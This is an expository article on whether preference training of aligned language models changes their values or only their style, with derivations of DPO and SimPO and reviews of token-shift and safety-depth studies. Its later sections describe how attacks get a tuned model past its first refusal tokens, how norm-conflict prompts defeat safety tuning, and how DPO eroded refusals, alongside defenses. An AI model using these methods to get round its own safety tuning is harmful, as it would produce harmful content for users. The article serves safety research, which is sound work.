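# Does preference training of already aligned language models instil values or only adjust style?

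## What preference training optimizes, and how values could be told apart from style

Preference training, also called preference optimization, adjusts a language model using pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model has judged one answer in each pair better, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Companies and academic groups use the technique to make assistants more helpful, safer or more pleasant to read, and they often apply it to models that have already been tuned this way. Researchers disagree about what this further round does. Some think it can change a model's values, meaning which considerations take priority when the model gives advice, takes a side or refuses. Others think it mostly changes how the model writes and leaves the standards behind its answers as earlier training set them.

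### From base model to preference optimization

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions, so that it behaves as an assistant. Preference optimization usually comes after SFT.

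Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older form of preference optimization. Developers sample pairs of answers from the SFT model, ask people which they prefer, and use those judgements to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. The language model then generates new answers, and training pushes it towards the ones with high scores. Offline methods skip this generation step and train on a fixed collection of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

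Studies start from different kinds of models, and a result for one kind may not hold for another. Some start from a base model. Many start from a model tuned only on demonstrations, so that the researchers know its full training history. Others start from a released aligned checkpoint, such as Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has already been through its developer's assistant and safety tuning. The dispute over values and style most directly concerns these aligned checkpoints, but much of the evidence comes from the other two kinds.

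Labels in papers can mislead about which kind of model preference training starts from. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) ran experiments in a "Base" and an "Instruct" setup. In the Base setup, they first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on an open set of dialogues, so preference training started from an SFT-only model. In the Instruct setup, they started from the companies' released chat models and noted that outsiders could not tell whether those models had gone through SFT alone or the full RLHF pipeline. The Base runs also used a public preference dataset, whereas for the Instruct runs they sampled five answers per prompt from the model itself and used a scoring model to pick the best and the worst. A difference between the two setups can therefore come from the starting model or from the data.

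### From a reward to a loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most used offline method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the objective that RLHF already used. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and r(x,y) for its reward. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The objective is:

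maximize over π:  E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over prompts and over answers drawn from π. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π concentrates on answers that are unlikely under π_ref. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

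This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimization of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, and the two terms merge into a single logarithm, log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The product in the denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). The result is a proper probability distribution:

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

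The quantity to minimize is now the divergence between π and π∗, minus log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, the optimum is π∗.

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless for text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

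r(x,y) = β · log( π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Preference data come in through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that people prefer the chosen answer y_w to the rejected answer y_l depend only on the gap between their rewards:

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. It remains to put the trainable model π_θ in the place of the unknown optimum and to look for the parameters θ that make the recorded preferences most probable. That gives the DPO loss:

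L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

Each training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so all pairs count equally. The formula uses nothing else about a pair, so if the chosen answer is both more honest and better formatted, it doesn't distinguish which of the two qualities made that answer win.

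### What changes without a reference policy

Simple preference optimization (SimPO), the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, drops π_ref. The reward of an answer becomes its average log-probability per token, and the loss adds a margin γ by which the chosen answer should lead:

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ) ]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Without the division by length, the trained models produced long and repetitive text.

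DPO measures how the probabilities of the two answers have changed since training began, so a pair can satisfy its objective even if the rejected answer remains more probable. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO directly optimizes the probabilities that govern generation, but its loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The measured divergence still stayed small, which they attributed to a low learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models. They also warned that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

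Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derived the theoretical optimum of SimPO's core objective. The derivation is the same as DPO's, except that an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many answers, replaces the KL penalty. The optimum is proportional to exp(r/α), where α takes the place of β, and it does not depend on the starting model, π_ref. (SimPO's length division and margin are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation.) In practice, the starting model still provides the initial weights and, when developers sample the pairs from it, the data.

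### Why reweighting leaves the question open

DPO's ideal solution reweights the starting model by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula implies that preference training can only change the probabilities of answers the model could already give, but this does not establish that it adjusts style and leaves values alone.

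A small calculation shows how little follows. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and only answer C earns a reward, of 1.

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 88.5% | 84.6% | 0.4% |
| B | 0 | 9% | 8.8% | 8.5% | 0.04% |
| C | 1 | 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

The probability of answer C barely changes at β = 1 but rises from 1% to 99.6% at β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues. That rise adds about 4.6 units of divergence, and the penalty is β times the divergence. At β = 1 the penalty would exceed the 0.99 gain in average reward, but at β = 0.1 it is only 0.46. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that raters prefer C to A in about 73% of comparisons. The trained model can therefore give C almost every time even though raters prefer A in more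 than a quarter of comparisons. The ratio of A to B stays at ten to one in every column, as in the starting model, because the two earn equal rewards.

If answers A and B advise a user to keep a promise and C advises breaking it, reweighting alone has reversed the model's advice. If all three give the same advice but C sets it out in bullet points, the same reweighting has changed only the layout.

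Under the formula, an answer with zero reference probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. This excludes almost nothing for language models, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities gives every token a value above zero. If π_ref is positive everywhere, reweighting can in principle produce any policy π, because π is the optimum for the reward β · log(π/π_ref). How far a particular training run moves the model from π_ref depends on β and the rewards implied by its preference pairs.

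In the ideal solution, the trained policy cannot give any probability to an answer that the reference policy rules out, but the loss that developers minimize on a finite set of pairs does not enforce this limit. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, gave a counterexample with three answers, whose reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second answer has probability zero, however the probability is split between the other two. A policy that gives 0.1 to the first answer and 0.9 to the third therefore minimizes the loss, even though the reference policy rules out the third answer and no rater ever saw it.

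Something similar happens in real networks. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) briefly fine-tuned three pretrained models on one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The probability of the chosen word fell at some point in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. The loss constrains only the gap between the two answers, and when a model represents them in similar ways, making one less likely also makes the other less likely. Base models without the initial fine-tuning behaved similarly.

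Another reason the mathematics cannot settle the matter is that the derivation allows the policy to take any form for each prompt separately, so it has no implications for prompts outside the training data. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, and only experiments can establish whether training it on preference pairs about promises also alters its advice about medicine.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

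In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential early statement of the idea that tuning affects manner more than substance. The hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully selected demonstrations, without any preference data. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

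This is indirect evidence about preference training of aligned models, because the experiment started from a base model and used only demonstrations. The hypothesis also sorts what a model learns into knowledge, capabilities and format, and the standards that guide a model's advice don't fit neatly into any of these. For example, a base model may contain every common argument for and against assisted dying, but that does not determine which side the tuned model's answers will favour.

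The study came closest to testing values in a small safety check. Of the 1,000 demonstrations, 13 showed a full or partial refusal of a toxic or malevolent request. The tuned model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. This result has two possible explanations, both consistent with the hypothesis. A few examples may be enough to instil a standard, or the model may have learned the standard in pretraining and the examples only elicited it.

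Later work is more cautious about the claim. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), such studies show that light methods can align a model to some degree, but they don't measure how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined, and offers a formal version of the claim.

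### Working definitions of style and value

Style is whatever can change in an answer while its claims, advice and decisions stay the same, such as length, headings, warmth and vocabulary. A value is a standard that guides what a model recommends or chooses. It shows in the stances the model takes and in its choices when two standards conflict. Both definitions describe what a model produces, so they do not assume that it cares about anything.

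Researchers who measure values in models define them in similar ways. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat values as the latent positions behind a model's answers to questions that call for judgement. They estimate these positions from how often the model takes a supportive, opposing or neutral stance on a topic. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) adopts the psychologist Milton Rokeach's idea that values are standards that guide action and are most visible when challenged. Its test cases are scenarios with exactly two possible actions, each supported by one of two competing values.

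Ordinary people can draw roughly the same line. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, gave raters definitions of deep values and shallow preferences and asked them to rate pairs of each on a scale from −2 (deep) to +2 (shallow). Pairs of moral values averaged −0.98, and pairs of shallow preferences, such as formal against informal address, averaged 0.34. Not counting midpoint ratings, raters put 70% of items on the expected side, and 90% after the researchers kept only the best shallow items. The distinction is usable, though many preferences proposed as "mere style" do not seem shallow to everyone.

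Stances alone are a weak measure of a model's values, because it can endorse a value and then not act on it. In *STONIC* (2026), endorsement of a value in isolation predicted the choice under conflict in only 10 of 35 tested configurations. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the model first rates whether each of ten basic values should be encouraged when advising a user, and then writes the advice, so that researchers can compare the two. A model's priorities can also shift between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, according to evidence reviewed in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), so a before-and-after comparison has to keep the format constant.

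Rewording is a practical way to check whether a measurement captures values, because a result that changes with the wording reflects something other than a value. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) infers values from models' decisions in clinical cases. Those decisions held steady when the cases were paraphrased but changed when the values at stake changed.

Some common effects of tuning sit on the border:

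- **Hedging.** "This may not be wise" can be a politer form of "don't do this", which is style. It can also express lower confidence or weaker advice, and then a claim or a recommendation has changed. The way to find out is to ask for a decision and see whether it differs.
- **Neutrality.** A model that lists arguments on both sides of immigration policy may be following a habit of layout. Bhatia and colleagues nevertheless count neutral as a stance alongside support and opposition, with good reason: declining to take sides on a question is itself a choice about what to tell the user.
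- **Refusal tone.** An apology before a refusal is style, since the user gets no help either way. The rubric in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) separates the harder cases. It distinguishes a flat refusal from a refusal that offers an alternative, and full compliance from compliance that labels the content as satire or as wrong. A move from refusing to complying is a change of decision. An added disavowal leaves the requested content in place but alters what the model asserts about it, so it falls partly on each side.

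### Four tests of a change in values

If a model's stance changes on the topics used in preference training, the training could have instilled values or only adjusted style. Stronger evidence for values would be that the change carries over to new situations, survives prompts that push against it, persists under further training, or appears in the model's internal representations. All four require a comparison with the same model before preference training, and each can mislead when used alone.

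**Carrying over to new situations.** Value and style usually occur together in training data, so Ashkinaze and colleagues designed a way to separate them. In their examples, a user always prefers, say, an option that combines avoiding harm with formal language over one that combines justice with informal language. The new choice pairs avoiding harm with informal language and justice with formal language, so a model has to follow either the value or the wording. Nine models followed the value in only 30% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%. These models learned from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights, and were predicting a user's choices rather than making their own. But the same swap can be used to test a model after preference training. If the trained preference follows the value into new subjects when the style points the other way, phrasing cannot explain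 it. Without the swap, a preference that carries over to new subjects is weak evidence of a value, since a habit of using bullet points learned on cooking questions will also spread to medical ones. A failure to carry over doesn't rule out a value either, because the model may have acquired a real but narrow standard.

**Surviving contrary prompting.** In this test, researchers instruct the model to go against the trained value, or argue against that value, and check whether the model still acts on it. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses pro, neutral and con conditions and scores how closely each answer matches either of two conflicting values. Even a base checkpoint shifted with the perspective in the prompt and redistributed its priorities under pressure. Some shift is therefore normal in any language model, and the useful measure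 is how much less a model's answers shift after training than before.

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that preference tuning reinforces shallow dispositions, which attackers defeat by setting one norm against another, such as helpfulness against harmlessness, in situations the training data did not cover. The essay compares these dispositions to people's moral heuristics, which also break down in unusual cases. But people whose heuristics fail still hold values, which weakens the case for concluding from a successful attack that a model lacks a value. A model may also give way because it was trained to follow instructions, which is itself a norm. Resistance does not show that a model holds a value either, since one that repeats a fixed refusal phrase may resist argument very well.

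**Persisting under further training.** A change is fragile if a few training steps on unrelated data erase it. An aligned model's refusals can weaken even under training meant to strengthen them. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a released aligned model, on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two answers the model represented too similarly prevented most of the damage.

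How easily further training removes a behaviour is a poor guide to whether it was a value, because training directly against a behaviour can remove almost anything, including style. Durability is also ambiguous, since a turn of phrase can survive many rounds of training. A fairer test would train the model further on data unrelated to the value, and also track a stylistic habit acquired in the same run as the value. If the stance fades while the formatting stays, or the reverse, that difference is more informative than the fading alone.

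**Showing in internal representations.** As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations at each layer, and researchers can train a simple classifier, or probe, to read information from them. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) looked in the activations of five instruction-tuned models for the priority between conflicting values, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For pairs of values whose labels the method had not seen, their readouts scored between 0.69 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the method had labels for the pair, readouts taken from the prompt, before the model began to answer, scored 0.79 to 0.88, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.68 to 0.70. The activations therefore held information that was hard to get from the wording alone.

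A probe alone can't show that a model uses the information it contains. Che and Wu tested for an effect on behaviour using steering vectors, directions that they added to the activations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, without retraining it. The model's trade-offs shifted as intended on all eight pairs of values they evaluated. This is causal evidence that such directions can influence decisions in an instruction-tuned model. It doesn't show which stage of training produced them, because a base model trained on a great deal of moral argument may represent the same conflicts. Crediting preference training would require evidence that it changed the directions or their effect on choices, and that a training run of similar size that targeted only style did not.

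## Which tokens change between a base model and its tuned version

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared three released chat models, token by token, with their base models. They found that the tuned and base versions mostly agree on the next token, and concluded that tuning chiefly teaches a base model the language style of an assistant. Each comparison covers everything the developer did after pretraining, so none separates the effects of preference training from those of SFT.

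### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

First the tuned model answers a prompt, taking its most probable token at every step. The researchers then go back through the answer. At each position they give the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and look up how it ranks the token that the tuned model chose. If that token ranks first, the position counts as unshifted. Rank 2 or 3 makes it marginal, and any lower rank makes it shifted. Lin and colleagues reported these shares for three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters:

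| Base model | Tuned model | Tuning | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | SFT and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | SFT | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-instruct | SFT | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

Llama-2-chat and Vicuna share a base model, but different groups trained them on different data. The extra three percentage points for Llama-2-chat could equally come from RLHF or from these other differences.

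The factual words in an answer mostly fall at unshifted positions. For example, when Llama-2-chat names the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" is also the base model's first choice. The base model can also produce the answer fluently when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Tokens that often shift in Llama-2-chat include "Thank", "Hello", "Great", "However", "cannot", "apolog" (the start of "apologize") and the marker that ends an answer.

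Lin and colleagues call these tokens stylistic, including those in safety disclaimers. That label is too broad if style means what can change while an answer's claims and decisions stay the same. "Hello" is stylistic in this sense, but "cannot" often begins a refusal, which is a decision. For one of the two SFT-only models, the frequently shifted tokens also include "ethical", "fair", "truth", "respect" and "harm".

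Some of the shift may come from the prompts. The base model received a template containing only the question, while each tuned model received its official template. For Llama-2-chat, that template includes a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question). A system prompt that asks for safe and respectful answers could make a word like "harmful" more likely even if training had changed nothing.

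The base and tuned models' predictions differ less as an answer goes on. At each position, Lin and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and the rank and probability that the base model assigned to the tuned model's token. The divergence falls over the answer, while the probability rises close to 1 towards the end. The average rank is already below 5 after about the fifth token.

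### Getting similar behaviour from a prompt

If tuning mainly selects a style, a prompt might be able to select it too. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens that they placed before each question to a base model. It begins with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with chatbot-style example answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. For the last question, the example answer is a refusal that includes sympathy and a suggestion to report the theft.

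GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary prompts on five qualities, such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 harmful or provocative prompts. The overall score is the average of all six scores.

| Base model | Version | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Bare template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7b | URIAL prompt | 4.33 | 4.29 |
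| Llama-2-7b | Tuned (Llama-2-7b-chat) | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7b | URIAL prompt | 4.63 | 4.92 |
| Mistral-7b | Tuned (Mistral-7b-instruct) | 4.44 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70b | Bare template | 3.33 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-70b | URIAL prompt | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70b | Tuned (Llama-2-70b-chat) | 4.67 | 5.00 |

The prompt did worse than tuning on the weakest base model and better on the other two. When people compared answers to 100 of the prompts, they preferred the prompted Mistral model's answer in 20.0% of pairs and the tuned model's in 8.9%, and rated the two equal in 71.1%.

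This is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a chatbot needs to write a useful answer. It is weaker evidence about values, because the URIAL prompt tells the model which values to follow and includes a worked refusal. Without those instructions and that example, the base models scored about 1.5 on safety. Adding plain question-and-answer examples, with no system prompt and no attention to style, raised Llama-2-7b's safety score only to 1.97. Adding five more examples to URIAL, one of them about safety, raised the safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 and lowered every other score. A base model can evidently follow many different standards in its answers, and something has to determine which it follows by default, which training can do for every conversation and a prompt for only one.

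Models with similar scores can also make different decisions. When asked for a clever twist in a murder mystery, Llama-2-70b-chat refused, saying it could not promote harmful activities, while the prompted base model offered ten ideas. The tuned model balanced helpfulness and caution differently, but its perfect safety score did not reflect this.

### Borrowing words from a smaller tuned model

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, turned the token-shift finding into a method for steering a large base model without training it. They first repeated the rank test on larger models, again counting a position as changed when the tuned model's token ranked below third in the base model's predictions. Base models tended to give their top token a low probability at these positions. When Llama-2-70b gave its top token a probability below 0.1 on mathematics problems, it disagreed with its tuned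 version more than 90% of the time. A cut-off of 0.5 identified over 80% of the changed positions while flagging only 11% of all positions.

In this method, the large base model generates text until the probability of its top token drops below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A much smaller tuned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The scores below are averages over eleven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

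| Family | Large base model | Small tuned model | Base model with nudging | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70b and 7b) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27b and 2b) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7b and 1b) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Since the small model contributes only about a tenth of the words, most of the ability behind these scores must already be in the large base model, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. The experiment also shows that words that look purely stylistic can change whether the model answers correctly. In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a team, 26 get called back, and the model is asked how many did not make it. Llama-2-70b on its own immediately answered 21. When a tuned model inserted "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and reached the right answer, 17.

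The method provides little evidence about values. Fei and colleagues use "alignment" to mean mainly the ability to follow instructions, and distinguish this from conforming to human values or norms. When the nudged model refuses an unsafe request, the words that start the refusal may well come from the small model, which has been safety-tuned. The small model's words also don't always match those the large tuned model would have used. On a mixed set of open-ended and safety prompts, the large tuned model's choice was among the small model's top three at 70% of the changed positions for Llama-2, 60% for Gemma-2 and 47% for OLMo.

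### What the share of shifted tokens leaves out

The rank test measures how well a base model predicts the next token of an answer that the tuned model has already begun, which can differ greatly from how likely the base model is to write that answer by itself.

A 200-token answer with ten shifted tokens has a shift rate of 5%. If the base model gives each of those ten tokens a probability of 0.01, its chance of producing all ten is 0.01^10, or 10^−20, even if it reproduces the other 190 with certainty. Any particular long text is improbable, so this chance should be compared with the tuned model's. If the tuned model gives each of the ten tokens a probability of 0.5, its chance is about 10^−3, and tuning has made the answer roughly 10^17 times more likely. The KL divergence averages the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is about 39 here but was only about 4.6 in the earlier example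 of an answer that rose from 1% to 99.6%.

Tuning can greatly change what a model tends to write even if only a small share of tokens shift. That share also doesn't distinguish changes in style from changes in values, since ten shifted tokens in greetings and headings count the same as ten in moral advice.

A single token can also determine the rest of a reply. Suppose a base model would begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" and the tuned model begins with "I cannot". Given those two words, the base model may predict the rest of the refusal quite well. In a refusal of 100 tokens, the rank test would then count only one or two tokens as shifted, even though the model now refuses instead of complying. A cheerful answer with eight new greetings and transitions would have at least four times as many shifted tokens, even if its advice were unchanged.

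A change of stance may not count as a shift. Suppose a user asks whether to report a colleague for padding expenses, and the base model gives "No" a probability of 0.40 and "Yes" 0.35. If the tuned model gives "Yes" 0.95, the position is only marginal, because "Yes" was the base model's second choice. If tuning instead raises "No" from 0.40 to 0.95, the position is unshifted, even though a user who asks repeatedly used to get varying advice and now almost always gets the same answer. When a question has only two or three possible stances, the base model may already rank all of them near the top, so the test is least sensitive on the questions where a model's values would show most directly.

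Differences in content can also spread over a whole answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) found that tuning suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful material and produces longer answers, each covering information that the base model would distribute over several. For a list of renewable energy sources, the result is just a fuller answer. On a contested moral question, a base model might argue for one side in one sample and for the other in the next. If the tuned model presents both sides every time, it has adopted a neutral stance, even though each sentence could be easy for the base model to predict.

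Disagreement does not always fade over the course of an answer, either. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied a similar test to a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning. They counted any disagreement over the top token, which is a looser criterion than a rank below third. Disagreement with a 1.5-billion-parameter instruct model fell to about 20% of tokens early in the response, then rose to around 30% and stayed there. Size alone cannot explain this, since a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. The large model and the instruct model typically disagreed on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", often at the start of a sentence. A "wait" can lead the model to recheck its work, even though such words look like verbal habits. Li and colleagues concluded that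 reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction-following.

These problems concern the conclusions drawn from the count. Lin and colleagues are still right that the facts in a tuned model's answers mostly come from pretraining.

### Isolating the DPO step

No published study appears to have applied the rank test to a DPO step on an already aligned model. The existing comparisons either start from the base model or use a different kind of training.

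In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained three models separately with SFT and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then examined how output patterns and token probabilities changed. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. Although the paper calls the starting points base models, two come from the instruction-tuned Qwen3 family and the third had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers. The study is therefore more relevant to aligned checkpoints than one that starts from a pretrained model. However, the training rewarded correct solutions to reasoning problems, not a preference for one value over another. The two methods also used different data. SFT mixed the new problems with ordinary mathematics, while the main GRPO runs used a smaller, filtered set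 of the new problems, so a difference between their token shifts could come from either the method or the data.

A direct test would run DPO on an instruct model and keep a copy of the original, which DPO already uses as its reference policy. Both models would have to receive the same template and system prompt, which removes one weakness of the original comparison. The trained model would answer a set of prompts, and the researchers would compute two values for every token: its rank in the untrained copy, which takes the place of the base model, and the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. The log-ratios show changes in probability that leave the ranks the same. Their sum over an answer, multiplied by β, is also the score that the DPO loss compares between chosen and rejected answers.

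The test should also run in the other direction, with the untrained copy writing answers and the trained model scoring them, because an answer that DPO has made rare will rarely appear in the trained model's outputs. The prompts should include questions that call for judgement, because most of the prompts Lin and colleagues used ask for information or help with a task, and on these even a large change in values might leave few traces.

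To tell style from values, the researchers could then take the positions with the largest log-ratios, replace the trained model's token with the one the untrained copy rates most likely, let the trained model finish the answer, and check whether its recommendation changes. If replacing "Great question" with "Well" leaves the advice intact, the original wording was a matter of style. A second DPO run on pairs that differ only in length and layout would show how many shifts to expect when the data contain no difference in values.

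### The first few tokens of a refusal

In safety tuning, the position of a change matters as much as its size. Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), compared the tuned and base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma on harmful requests with harmful answers. For each position k, they measured how far the two models' predictions diverge given the request x and the first k−1 tokens of the answer y, and averaged over the dataset:

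KL(k) = average over (x,y) of D_KL( π_aligned(·|x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(·|x, y_<k) )

The divergence between the base and tuned models is large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The text here comes from a fixed set of harmful answers, whereas Lin and colleagues used text that the tuned models had written. The result therefore shows that once a harmful answer has begun, a tuned model continues it much as the base model would. Similarly, a base model that starts with a refusal phrase tends to keep refusing. Many attacks exploit the tuned model's behaviour by getting it past its opening words, after which it often gives the rest of the harmful answer.

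Qi and colleagues proposed training models to break off a harmful answer partway. Each training example consists of a harmful request, the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Mixing in ordinary instruction data preserves the model's usefulness. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried this method on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a released aligned model, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. After a harmful opening of 25 tokens, the trained model produced a harmful answer in 3.8% of cases, compared with 75.3% for a version fine-tuned on the same requests with ordinary refusals. Both runs used SFT, so the difference comes from the examples, not the type of loss.

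This weakens any general claim that tuning can only reach the surface. Results from other recent methods also weaken it, since the divergence appears wherever the training places the decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess a request before it commits to a decision, and the divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and the divergence stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general ones.

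For preference training, the closest measurement comes from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which scores how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. At positions 20 to 100, standard DPO averaged 3.3 across three models, so its effect extended beyond the opening words. A curriculum that introduces the training material in stages reached 9.0. Suppression summed over all positions also grew about threefold, so the curriculum seems to have strengthened the effect everywhere more than it moved it deeper, although the paper describes the result as deeper alignment.

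Even where the outputs change only at the start, the internal processing may not be shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of an answer and read the model's activations there. Harmful content became easier to detect from these activations as the answer progressed, while activations at the ordinary answer tokens gave a much weaker signal. A model can thus hold information that its current answer is harmful and still continue it. This result does not show whether safety tuning put that information there.

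### Why late tokens may receive weaker training

SFT and DPO both train on entire answers, so it is not obvious why their effects should concentrate at the beginning. Lyu and colleagues derive an explanation from what they call autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. Their proof assumes an idealized version, in which every training answer has a position t_c after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, for an arbitrarily small ε.

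The softmax function turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If the next token has probability p, raising its score increases its log-probability at a rate of 1 − p. This rate is 0.99 for an unlikely token with p = 0.01, and 0.01 for a predictable one with p = 0.99. Training therefore has a large effect on the first word of a refusal, to which the base model assigned a low probability, and very little on the hundredth, which was already likely.

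The proof extends this to all the scores at once and then to the model's weights. If the scores change with the weights at a rate of at most C, the probabilities at late positions change at a rate below C·√(2ε). The SFT loss is a sum of log-probabilities over the tokens of the refusal, so its late terms contribute little to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. DPO uses the same kind of sum for each of its two answers. Late tokens of the rejected, harmful answer also produce small gradients, so DPO initially does least to suppress the tokens that continue a harmful answer most predictably.

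One training step therefore barely changes the late predictions. They remain predictable, so the next step also changes them little, and the argument repeats for a fixed number of steps. Repeating it requires the gradients and the curvature of the probabilities to stay within fixed bounds, and the learning rate to be smaller the more steps there are. Together these conditions limit how far the weights can move in total, so the theorem doesn't cover training that moves them further. It also assumes that the model learns the first few tokens.

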